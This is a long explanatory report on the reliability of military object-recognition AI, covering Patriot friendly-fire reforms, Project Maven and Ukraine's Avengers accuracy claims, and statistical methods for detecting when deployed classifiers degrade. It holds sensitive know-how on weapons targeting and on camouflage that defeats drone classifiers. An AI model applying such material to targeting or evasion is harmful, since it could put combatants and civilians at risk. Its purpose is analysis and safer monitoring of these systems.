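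Real observations of aircraft, like repeated passes over the same vehicles on a range, are not independent. A transponder that fails before takeoff may stay silent for the whole flight, so every battery that interrogates the aircraft gets no reply. The 20,000 observations in the exercise come from only 2,000 flights, so they provide at most 2,000 independent checks of whether an aircraft's IFF was working.

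### Changes after the losses

The quickest change was to the authority to fire. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, so the order effectively ended Patriot's role in the fighting. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived for it to engage, and the units did not fire again in that war. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

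The Army later added a Weapon Safe setting, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, it replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. The setting should prevent a repeat of the misunderstanding over the F/A-18, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew chose to fire and needed better information or more time to decide correctly.

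Britain concentrated on IFF and airspace coordination. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after takeoff, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that its cockpit warned of every type of IFF failure. The recommendations in the Ministry of Defence summary include follow-up on US action by British liaison officers, but no new criteria for Patriot, which was an American system.

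The Army developed new software, PDB-6, to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. The public accounts do not say whether the software narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles or let units set them for each theater. The Army also tested a new coordination center at battalion headquarters, meant to give the people making firing decisions a better picture of the airspace.

Training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches operators to question the system's classification, with mixed results. During the operational test of PDB-6, Hawley found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent. In 2017 he wrote that similar errors continued in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

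## Project Maven and drone recognition in Ukraine

The developers of Project Maven, the US military's program for recognizing objects in drone video, expected the software to make mistakes in a new region and replaced the recognition model within days. Patriot, by contrast, used the same missile criteria in every theater. Maven's developers also wanted operators to choose how confident the software had to be before it displayed a detection.

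### The first deployment

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Maven in April 2017 because the military was collecting far more drone video than analysts could watch. Allen (2017) reports that people labeled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. The team needed so many because altitude, image resolution, viewing angle and the number of objects in view all vary.

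According to a Defense One report that UAS Vision reprinted, the team trained the software on thousands of hours of archived video from drones in the Middle East. Even 1,000 hours at 25 frames per second contain 90 million frames, so the labeled images could have covered only a tiny part of the archive.

In December 2017, analysts began using Maven on live video from ScanEagle, a small drone. A few days later, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. After little more than a week and six revisions, it was correct about 80% of the time. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the program's director, explained that a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals missing from some of the training video.

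Defense One reported that this trial took place in the Middle East. According to C4ISRNET, Lt. Col. Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, said in May 2018 that the first algorithm had gone to Africa Command, where staff retrained it six times in five days. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, gives the location as Somalia. The dates and the number of updates match well enough that all three are probably describing the same deployment.

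None of these accounts explains how the team measured accuracy. If the team tested each new model on later video from the same area, the software may have partly learned the local background, as networks did with MSTAR, and the improvement could be smaller elsewhere.

Accounts of users' reactions also conflict. Allen wrote in December 2017 that military analysts strongly praised the software. But Manson says in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that it marked far too many things and its boxes flickered, so the analysts soon stopped using it. The boxes flickered because the software judged each frame separately. If a truck's score varies between 0.45 and 0.55 and the threshold is 0.5, the box around it will keep appearing and disappearing.

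*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, adds that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time, even after analysts had begun to find it useful. This may not contradict the official 80%. If a video shows 100 objects and the software draws 200 boxes, 80 of them correct, it has found 80% of the objects, but 60% of its boxes are wrong.

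### From an operator's correction to a new model

Floyd described how Maven turned mistakes in the field into training data.

1. An analyst sees a mistake, such as a palm tree labeled as a person, and presses a button marked "train AI".
2. The software saves the frames just before and just after that moment.
3. The team sends the frames out of the theater to people who correct the labels.
4. The developer retrains the model with the corrected frames.
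5. The team installs the new model in the field.

The team had expected this to take a long time, but Floyd said it could take a day or less.

The result depends on the quality of the new labels. Some of the early labelers were airmen waiting for security clearances, and Floyd was pleased with their work. Manson told The Wire China that military volunteers were inconsistent and sometimes wrote swear words on the images. The team then turned to commercial companies, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone.

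The corrections also depend on what analysts notice. A box around a palm tree is easier to spot than a person the software failed to mark, so analysts may use the button to report more false alarms than missed objects. A model retrained mainly on false alarms could assign lower confidence scores in general, and at the same threshold it would then display fewer real objects too.

Each retraining can change the distribution of scores, and therefore the abstention rate, even if the threshold stays the same. With six retrainings in five days, a weekly average would combine results from up to seven models. A jump on Wednesday could come from new terrain or from Tuesday night's update, and only a record of which model was running when would help to tell them apart.

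Such rapid changes were part of the plan. Floyd said that anyone who deploys an imperfect system knows they will retrain it from day one, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa*. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that Col. Drew Cukor, who ran Maven day to day, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in active wars, arguing that this was the only way to improve them and teach people to use them.

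### A confidence setting for each operator

Floyd also described a "slide rule" for confidence. Some operators might want to see only detections with a score of at least 80%. Others might lower the setting to 20%, because the extra detections could include objects people would normally overlook. Floyd said the software had already found things human analysts missed. In one case Manson describes, it marked a person hiding in the bushes during a raid, although the public accounts don't give the confidence setting.

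With this design, the software abstains by not displaying a detection. An analyst watching the same video can still find the object. If the software is searching an area too large for anyone to check, no one finds the object, as with the road-scene and sonar detectors.

When operators choose the threshold, the abstention rate partly reflects their preferences. In the invented example below, the software scores 1,000 possible objects in a familiar region and another 1,000 in a new one.

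| Region and setting | Displayed | Abstention rate | Wrong among those displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar region, 80% | 150 | 85% | 10% |
| Familiar region, 20% | 600 | 40% | 47.5% |
| New region, 80% | 50 | 95% | 20% |
| New region, 20% | 400 | 60% | 60% |

At either setting, the abstention rate is higher in the new region. But if the unit in the familiar region uses the 80% setting and the unit in the new region uses the 20% setting, their abstention rates are 85% and 60%. The share of wrong detections is six times as high in the new region, but a headquarters that compared only the two abstention rates might conclude that the software was working better there.

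A fair comparison of the units would require the software to store every score, including those it didn't display, so that someone could recalculate both rates at the same setting. The units would also need the same rule for what counts as a possible object. A detector can propose thousands of boxes in one scene, most of them with scores near zero, and counting them all would push every abstention rate close to 100%.

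Operators can have good reasons for choosing different thresholds. People involved in Maven told Manson that the military would accept more risk at sea, where a missed shot hits water, than in a city, where it may hit civilians. A lower threshold also gives analysts more detections to check. One officer described approving the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If people review detections at that speed, the threshold may filter out more detections than they do.

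### Accuracy in snow, jungle and at sea

The best-known figures for Maven come from Bloomberg in 2024. According to York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* also summarizes the figures, but says they came from tests and covered objects in general, and that the people were analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

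Neither summary gives the number of images or the confidence setting, or specifies whether the analysts and the software were tested on the same images. It is also unclear whether a failure meant missing a tank or misidentifying it. Manson says the Maven team had trouble judging its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance, so the comparison with 84% may come from a later stage of the program or from a single exercise.

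The earlier formula for an ideal system applies if the figures measure accuracy when the software had to identify every object, but not if it was already withholding detections below a threshold. In the first case, to match the analysts' 84% accuracy on the objects it identified, Maven would have to abstain on at least 1 − 0.60 / 0.84 = 29% of all objects, and at least 64% in snow.

Manson said in the 2026 interview with The Wire China that the algorithms had become good enough in deserts, but their accuracy fell to 30% or lower when the team used them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, according to Manson, the algorithms couldn't recognize tanks or objects in snow. They also couldn't tell when a tank had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing damage after a strike.

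The US military responded by collecting more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and having its contractors retrain the algorithms. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says some of this retraining took place overnight. Detection scores, which had fallen to between 10% and 30%, slowly began to recover. A model trained on images of a column on a road may still have trouble with single tanks hidden among trees.

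Manson doesn't say whether "detection scores" means the share of objects found or the software's confidence in each detection. The difference matters for abstention because if typical confidence fell to between 10% and 30%, an operator who had set the minimum confidence to 80% would have seen almost nothing, and the failure would have been obvious. In the Air Force test described in 2021, by contrast, the program's estimate of its own accuracy stayed high.

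Retraining has worked less well at sea. In 2023, the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships. The resulting algorithms can recognize a Chinese destroyer in demonstrations, but Manson reports that their accuracy is still unsatisfactory. On a drone boat with only one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can make the software lose track of a ship.

Maven has since grown into Maven Smart System, a platform that combines many kinds of data, and the United States used it in the 2026 war against Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that outdated intelligence most likely caused the strike on a school in Minab, so the strike is not evidence about recognition thresholds.

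### Ukraine's Avengers system

Ukraine has its own recognition software, Avengers, which searches drone video for Russian equipment and is part of DELTA, the military's digital map and command system. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence states in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* that Avengers can identify 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single unit in 2.2 seconds.

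The same 70% figure has appeared in several official statements with different meanings. In Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025), Ukraine's defense minister gives 70% as the accuracy in detecting "unique equipment units". In August 2026, according to Janes, the ministry said a system trained on its Avengers Labs platform detected 70% of all targets in real time and processed more than 100,000 drone video streams a month.

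A "unique unit" presumably means that a vehicle counts once, however many frames it appears in. A detection rate per vehicle will usually be higher than a rate per frame, and the difference can be large. If a detector had a 10% chance of finding a vehicle in any one frame, and the frames were independent, its chance of finding the vehicle at least once in 12 frames would be 1 − 0.9¹² = 72%. Real frames are far from independent, so the actual gain would be smaller.

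The total number of targets is also uncertain, and a 70% detection rate can't be calculated without it. If people counted the vehicles by watching the same video, they would have missed any that were hidden too well for either them or the software to detect, and the true rate would be below 70%.

The figure also does not show differences between conditions. Digital State, a Ukrainian government website, says Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light, but gives no separate rates for each condition. In October 2025, the ministry was still working on night detection.

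It is hard to tell whether the system has improved. An unchanged 70% could mean that performance has been flat, that better models have only kept up with better camouflage, or that officials are still quoting an old measurement.

The abstention rate can't be calculated from the detection rate alone, because it also depends on how many false detections the software displays. Suppose the software scores 600 possible objects, of which 100 are real vehicles, and detects 70% of the vehicles. If it displays those 70 vehicles and 10 bushes, it has abstained on 520 of the 600 objects, or 87%, and 12.5% of its detections are wrong. If it displays the same 70 vehicles and 210 bushes, the abstention rate is 53% and 75% of its detections are wrong.

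None of the published figures described here for Maven or Avengers is an abstention rate, and it is unclear whether any military has released one for a recognition system used in the field.

### How quickly Ukraine can update its models

Ukraine has an unusually large supply of recent combat video. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* reports that the military adds new training data every day. In 2026, the defense ministry opened Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where companies can train and test models on realistic battlefield data. The ministry also runs a testing ground, Iron Range, which hosted more than 550 tests of military equipment in its first year.

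New data is added every day, but new models may be installed less often. In 2025 the minister spoke of a "series of updates" to automatic detection but didn't say how often they happened. For Maven, officials described a cycle of about a day.

Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that up to 12 British defense firms can also use Avengers Labs to train on Ukrainian data, although the data must remain inside Ukraine's system. Five million consecutive frames would be only about 56 hours of video at 25 frames per second. The platform may instead hold single frames from thousands of flights, which would be much more valuable.

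A British model trained this way will have learned what Russian vehicles look like in Ukraine. If Britain used it against different equipment in another country, its threshold would be as uncertain as Maven's was when the software moved from the desert to the Philippines.

Russia is doing something similar. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* (2026) reports that the Russian defense ministry has built a service that gives drone developers data from combat flights.

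### Paint, added armor and decoys

In 2026, photographs showed Russian trucks with zebra stripes. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes white paint over the usual dark green, covering most of the outside, including the wheels. Russia had earlier laid tires on parked aircraft to confuse weapons that compare sensor images with a stored image.

Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* that the stripes make trucks look unlike the images in a classifier's training data. Developers would need thousands of images of striped trucks to retrain it, and Russia could then change the pattern. Russia may already be changing it, since RFE/RL describes a later photograph of a truck with black and white swirls. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology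 initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was also continuously adapting, but gave no details.

Russian crews need only paint and time to produce a new pattern, but Ukrainian developers have to wait until drones have filmed enough trucks with that pattern. A rare pattern could therefore remain effective for longer than a common one.

Humphreys says that people can easily see through this disguise. Human review would therefore work well against it, as long as the software passes doubtful objects to an operator. If the stripes lower a truck's score and the software displays nothing, nobody may look at the truck.

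Added armor can have a similar effect by changing a tank's outline, or it can make the tank resemble another type of vehicle. A good decoy instead adds wrong detections without raising the abstention rate, as the new vehicle does in theater B of the worked example. It may also fool the operator who checks the image.

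## Using the abstention rate as an alarm in the field

Even if no military publishes abstention rates, a unit can calculate the rate from its own logs and compare it with the rate on the test range. The Pentagon's operational test office wants some monitoring of this kind. Alexander (2023), in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, calls it important to monitor drift in the behavior of deployed models, but gives no method. Suitable methods exist in factory quality control and machine learning research.

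### A control chart for the range and two theaters

Factories use control charts to distinguish ordinary variation in defect counts from a real change in the process. A unit could do the same by counting the abstentions in each window of 200 images.

If the abstention rate is p and the n images in a window are independent, the expected number of abstentions is np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). In the opening example, the system abstained on 16% of the range images, so a window of 200 images should have about 32 abstentions, with a standard deviation of 5.2. Control charts usually place their limits three standard deviations from the expected count, which here means an alarm at 48 or more abstentions, or at 16 or fewer. If nothing has changed, about one window in 350 gives a false alarm. A unit that processes 2,000 images a day would have one about every five weeks.

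In theater A, where woods raise the abstention rate to 43.5%, a window contains about 87 abstentions, so the first window will almost certainly trigger the alarm. In theater B, where a new enemy vehicle resembles a known one, a window contains about 31. The chart shows nothing unusual there, although the selective error has nearly tripled.

Smaller changes in the rate require larger windows. To detect a change from p₀ to p₁ with 90% probability, using the same three-standard-deviation limit, a window needs about

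n = [(3√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

images. The 1.28 comes from the normal distribution, which has 10% of its area more than 1.28 standard deviations above the average.

| Abstention rate in the theater | Images needed to detect the change from 16% |
|---|---|
| 43.5% (theater A) | 40 |
| 30% | 150 |
| 25% | 340 |
| 20% | 1,600 |
| 18% | 6,300 |
| 15.4% (theater B) | 68,000 |

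With windows of only 200 images, a rise in the abstention rate to 20% would trigger the alarm in about one window in eleven. In theater B, even a unit that waited for 68,000 images would learn only that the rate had fallen slightly.

The alarm also needs a lower limit to catch falls in the abstention rate. If a new sensor raised all the scores and the rate dropped to 5%, the expected count would be 10 abstentions per window, and more than 97% of windows would be at or below the lower limit. Without that limit, the unit might never investigate, because operators rarely complain about having fewer doubtful images to check.

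### Checking ten thresholds at once

A chart like this uses one threshold, so it can miss large changes in the scores above and below it if the share that passes stays the same. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) compares coverage at ten thresholds instead. Its detector needs no labels for the original or new images.

It uses two algorithms. The first finds a threshold for a chosen target coverage, such as 50%, and calculates a lower bound on the threshold's coverage. It starts with m images from the original source and a permitted risk δ, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues set at 1%.

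1. Score every image and sort the scores. The score is one minus the entropy, a measure of how evenly the network divides its confidence among the classes.
2. Take the score in the middle of the list as a candidate threshold, and count the images that pass it.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the true coverage at that threshold, to allow for luck in the sample.
4. If the bound is higher than the target, try a stricter threshold. Otherwise try a more lenient one. Each step halves the part of the list left to search.
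5. Stop after log₂ m steps, rounded up, and keep the last threshold and its bound.

With 49,000 images, the search takes 16 steps. Each bound uses one-sixteenth of δ, so all 16 hold simultaneously with at least 99% probability. The bound at each step is the coverage at which a sample of the same size would have only a δ/16 chance of containing more passing images than the real sample.

The second algorithm uses these bounds to test new images.

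1. Before deployment, run the first algorithm for ten target coverages, spread evenly from 10% to just below 100%. Store the ten thresholds and their bounds.
2. In each window of new images, measure the coverage at every threshold.
3. Wherever the coverage is below the bound, record the difference. Record zero everywhere else.
4. Average the ten numbers, and use a t-test to judge whether the average is further above zero than chance would explain. If it is, sound the alarm.

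With b for a bound and ĉ for the coverage in the window, the average is

V = (1/10) Σ max(0, b − ĉ)

Checking the extra thresholds can reveal a change that a single threshold would miss. On 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside ImageNet's classes, coverage was normal at the 90% target but too low at stricter thresholds, with the largest shortfall near the 40% target. A control chart for a system tuned to abstain on 10% of images would not have shown the change. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues reduced their detector to a single threshold, it performed relatively poorly.

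They tested it with three ImageNet classifiers. In each of 15 random splits, they used 49,000 ImageNet photographs to set the bounds and drew windows of 10 to 1,000 images from the other 1,000. To create shifts, they added noise, rotated the images, zoomed out, or made tiny alterations calculated to mislead the network. They also used ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

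They compared the detector with six others. The strongest competitor applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to the softmax scores for each class. A simpler method compared the average entropy of the new and original images. For the ResNet50 classifier, the table gives the probability that each method ranks a shifted window as more suspicious than an unshifted one. Guessing would give 50%.

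| Method | 10 images | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at ten thresholds | 78% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on softmax scores | 61% | 87% | 94% | 100% |
| Average entropy | 64% | 74% | 84% | 90% |

These figures combine easy and hard cases. Ten images were enough to recognize ImageNet-A every time. A slight zoom, which lowered ResNet50's accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, was recognized 76% of the time with 200 images and 94% with 500.

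The detector is also fast, because it stores only ten thresholds and ten bounds. In a simulation with a million original images, it checked a window in about 0.5 milliseconds, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov method took 95 seconds.

For military use, one weakness of the alarm is that it reacts only to coverage that is too low, so a sensor that raised every score would not trigger it. A unit could correct this by calculating upper bounds in the same way.

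The other weakness is that the bounds describe long-run coverage, but coverage in a small window varies by chance. With 49,000 original images, the bound for the 50% target is less than one percentage point below the true coverage. Coverage in a window of 50 images has a standard deviation of seven points, so about half of all unshifted windows would violate that bound. The t-test must separate these chance violations from real ones, but it treats the ten results for each image as if they came from ten different images. The ranking figures in the table do not measure how often false alarms would occur at a given setting. A unit should therefore run the detector on many windows of range images first and use the results to choose the alarm level.

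Extra thresholds could help in theater B if the new vehicle passes at least one of them at a different rate than known vehicles do. Suppose a strict threshold passes 40% of the range images but only 10% of the new vehicle's. Coverage at that threshold would fall from 40% to 37% in theater B, and a unit could detect the drop with about 4,800 images instead of 68,000. If the new vehicle passed every threshold at the same rate as known vehicles, no number of images would be enough.

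### Video frames and mixed conditions

The control chart and the ten-threshold detector both assume independent images, but video frames are not independent. Suppose a window of 200 frames shows four vehicles for 50 frames each, and the system abstains on either all frames of a vehicle or none. A window with any doubtful vehicles would produce at least 50 abstentions, above the upper limit of 48, and a window without any would produce zero, below the lower limit of 16, so every window would give a false alarm.

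More generally, if frames come in groups of m and the results within a group have correlation ρ, then n frames contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.9, 200 frames are worth between four and five. The simplest remedy is to count each vehicle once per pass. Vehicles filmed on the same flight still share weather and lighting, so limits based on the variation between whole flights on the range are safer than limits from the formula for independent images.

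A harmless change in the mix of images can also cause false alarms. In the opening example, suppose the share of hard images rises from 20% to 35%. The abstention rate rises to 24%, and more than half of all windows trigger the alarm, but the selective error is 4.4%, still within the 5% limit. With separate charts for open and wooded ground, the rates would stay at 5% and 60%, and neither chart would produce more than its usual few false alarms.

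Separate charts can also reveal changes that cancel out in the total. One version of the example combined easier scenery with an odd-looking new vehicle, and the overall abstention rate stayed at exactly 16%. If the new vehicle is equally common in easy and hard scenes, and the system declares it equally often in both, the rate in easy scenes rises from 5% to 11%. A chart for those scenes would raise an alarm in about 70% of windows of 200.

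A unit can take the terrain from a map and the sensor from the flight log. The type of target is harder to establish because the system itself is trying to determine it, and the only label available for an abstention is the software's best guess. A sudden increase in doubtful images with the guess "T-72" could still point to a similar-looking vehicle. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) describes how to detect a change in class proportions without labels, but the method assumes that each class looks the same as before and only the proportions change, which is no longer true when a new vehicle appears.

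Separate charts react more slowly because each receives fewer images. Three terrains, two sensors and two broad target types make 12 charts. If a unit that processes 2,000 images a day divides them evenly, each chart completes a window of 200 images every 1.2 days, whereas a single chart would complete ten windows a day. If each chart gives a false alarm in one window out of 350, the unit will still get about one false alarm every five weeks, because the total number of windows is the same.

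### Checking after every image

Waiting for a window to fill delays the alarm, but repeating an ordinary test after every image makes a false alarm more likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a test with a 10% false alarm rate when run once. When they recalculated it as new data arrived, the false alarm rate quickly passed 10%.

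The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, can be checked after every image. It keeps a running total that starts at zero and never goes below it. Each abstention adds ln(p₁/p₀), and each declaration adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative if p₁ is higher than p₀. When the chart is set to detect a rise from p₀ = 16% to p₁ = 20%, each abstention adds 0.223 and each declaration subtracts 0.049. At the range's abstention rate, the total tends to drift back toward zero. At 20%, it grows by an average of 0.0056 per image.

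By standard approximations, an alarm level of about 6 gives roughly one false alarm per 90,000 images, the same rate as the upper limit on the 200-image chart. The CUSUM would detect a rise in the abstention rate to 20% after about 900 images on average, compared with 2,100 for the chart. In theater A, it would need about 90 images. A second running total can be used to detect falls.

A CUSUM needs a known starting rate and a chosen size of change. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses the conformal test martingale, which needs neither, and explains it as a series of bets.

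1. Give each new observation a score, and calculate the share of all observations so far that have lower scores. This share is the p-value. A random number settles ties.
2. If the source of the data has not changed, the p-values fall evenly between 0 and 1, and nobody can expect to profit by betting on them.
3. Start with a capital of 1. After each observation, multiply it by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1 for a bet on low p-values, +1 for a bet on high ones and 0 for no bet.
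4. Sound the alarm when the capital reaches a set level c.

If the bet is on low p-values, a value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, so 14 such values in a row would raise it from 1 to more than 100. If nothing has changed, the chance that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c, so it has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100.

The capital tends to shrink during a long stable period, so after a change it would have to recover before it could trigger an alarm. Vovk and colleagues therefore also apply a CUSUM to the bets. It compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value and sounds the alarm when the ratio reaches c. The average wait for a false alarm is at least c observations. A variant called Shiryaev-Roberts sums the ratios of the current capital to each earlier value and usually reacts slightly sooner.

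They tested these methods by training models to predict the quality of white wines and then switching to red. With a neural network, the basic method raised an alarm after a median of 55 red wines when it used the errors in predicted quality, which requires true quality ratings. It took only 29 when it used each wine's distance from the nearest white wine in the training data, which requires no ratings. However, the second alarm shows only that the wines are different, not that the predictions are worse.

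*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) reports that combining martingales that restart at different times shortens detection delays. A military unit could apply the method to confidence scores, with or without this combination, by placing the scores from the range images first in the sequence as a reference.

### Separating harmful changes from harmless ones

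Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that sounds an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the original data. As true labels arrive for the new data, it calculates a lower bound on the new error rate that remains valid however often someone checks it. The alarm sounds when

lower bound on new error > upper bound on original error + tolerance

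In one experiment, the alarm was tested on a network for handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points and images altered by motion blur, zigzag lines or moving the digit within the image. Only moving the digit consistently triggered the alarm, although people would probably find it the least disturbing of the three changes. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10 photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. The test behind the alarm needs labels, though they can arrive late. The software library MAPIE offers a version of this test.

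*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes conformal martingales less sensitive to harmless changes by reweighting the original data to resemble the new mix of inputs. On medical spending data, a population change that did not make predictions less reliable set off the standard martingale but not the weighted one. The weighted martingale detected harmful changes in the same data after an average of 116 observations, compared with 537 for a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas with the same 1% limit on false alarms. It also needs true labels.

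In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the main model's error on each case. They choose a threshold on this estimate to separate likely large errors from small ones, and sound an alarm when the share of cases above it rises too far. That share is very similar to an abstention rate and has similar weaknesses. Their limit on false alarms no longer holds if good predictions that the second model rates as bad become more common, as could happen when every image is slightly dimmer. A confident mistake about a new vehicle might not raise the share.

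Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, base their alarm on disagreement instead. They train the last layer of a network to produce a range of plausible outputs, from which they draw many alternative sets of answers. For each batch of familiar data, they find the set that disagrees most with the network's main answers and record the share of cases on which it disagrees. In use, the alarm sounds if that share for a new batch exceeds the 90th percentile of the recorded shares.

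| New data | Detected with 10 cases | Detected with 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 99% |
| New photographs similar to CIFAR-10 | 40% | 74% |
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 69% |

The heart disease results varied widely between runs. On another set of hospital records, where accuracy barely changed over time, the method gave few alarms. The method depends on alternative answers that differ when the main one is wrong. If nearly all the alternative answers for the new vehicle are "T-72", the method will not detect the problem.

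Recent studies outside the military confirm that a system can make many errors without abstaining. In *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), a classifier using cell measurements misclassified about 16% of the people in a group tested at a different time. Its abstention rule accepted more than 95% of both the right and the wrong answers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that the confidence of Google's Gemini model changed only modestly when it received one-third as many video frames. Dropped frames in a drone's video link might likewise have little effect on the abstention rate.

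### Auditing declared images

The most direct protection against silent failure is to check a random sample of the images that the system has declared. People label each one without seeing the software's answer, and the unit counts the disagreements. If n images contain no errors, the unit can be 95% confident that the selective error is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 93 images this is 3.2%, the same as the selective error on the range in the opening example.

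Even if nothing had changed, though, only about one audit in 20 would find no errors, because a sample of 93 contains three on average at an error rate of 3.2%. To detect a change, a unit needs a larger sample and a limit that allows for some errors. With 200 images and an alarm at 12 errors, a system that performs as it did on the range gives a false alarm in about 3% of audits. In theater B, the alarm sounds in 96% of audits. This is far more effective than waiting for 68,000 images to detect a small fall in the abstention rate. Operators in theater B already receive 1,540 abstentions for every 10,000 images, so an audit of 200 would add 13% to their work.

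These percentages apply to one audit of a fixed size. A unit that wants to check the result after each label should use the bounds of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

Unlabeled images can reduce the number of audits needed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to guess labels for the images that nobody has checked. In its basic form, their estimate of the error rate is

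error on unchecked images, using guesses + (true error − error using guesses) on checked images

The part in brackets corrects for bad guesses, so the estimate is right on average even if the other model is poor. The method was tested on CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise, with one image checked and 15 left unchecked at each step. The error passed the permitted level at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the checked images did so at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no true labels, raised no alarm during the test.

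All three monitors were slow partly because they tracked the average error since the start, so good early results diluted the later ones. A unit should start a new average when it enters a new theater.

An audit will overstate the error rate if people check only the images that look suspicious, and understate it if they check only targets that several sources have confirmed. A unit can take extra samples from rare terrain or vehicle types, provided it weights the results by how common each is among all declarations. The unit also needs to review random stretches of the original video to count the objects that a detector missed.

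### Finding out what the target was

An audit needs correct labels, which may be hard to obtain in war. An analyst who looks at the same image as the software may make the same mistake, especially with a decoy or a new vehicle that resembles an old one. If analysts noticed only half of the errors in theater B, they would measure a selective error of 4.6% instead of 9.3%, and the chance that an audit of 200 images triggers the alarm would fall from 96% to about 22%.

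Better evidence can come from a second sensor, intercepted communications, troops on the ground or captured equipment. It often arrives late, and it covers some places and targets much better than others. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) lists selection and missing data among the well-known biases in labels gathered after deployment. A unit might learn far more about vehicles near its own lines than about those deep in enemy territory.

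Acting on a declaration can also destroy the evidence needed to check it. A vehicle may be impossible to identify after a strike, and one that escapes may never be seen again. Hospitals have a related problem. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses a warning system that reduced deaths by making doctors more likely to give antibiotics to high-risk patients. When the treatment works, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. A unit can avoid part of this problem by labeling its audit sample from images and other evidence collected before any strike.

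It can also fly over its own vehicles, whose types and positions it knows. This provides reliable labels under the theater's terrain, weather and sensor conditions, but not for new enemy equipment.

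## Resetting the threshold for a new theater

When monitoring shows that a system behaves differently in a new theater, the quickest response is to move the threshold. A unit can try to restore the tested coverage, so that operators receive about as many images as planners expected, or the tested selective error, so that people can rely on the labels as much as they did on the range. If the theater's images are harder, these aims require moving the threshold in opposite directions.

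### Theater A with a higher and a lower threshold

In theater A of the opening example, 70% of the images are hard, compared with 20% on the range. The range threshold produces an abstention rate of 43.5% and a selective error of 8.4%, above the 5% limit. The figures below for two other thresholds are also illustrative.

With a higher threshold, the system declares 85% of the easy images and gets 1% of those declarations wrong. It declares 15% of the hard images and gets 5% of those wrong. Coverage is 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.36, so the abstention rate is 64%. Wrong declarations make up 0.255 × 0.01 + 0.105 × 0.05 = 0.0078 of all images, so the selective error is 0.0078 / 0.36 = 2.2%.

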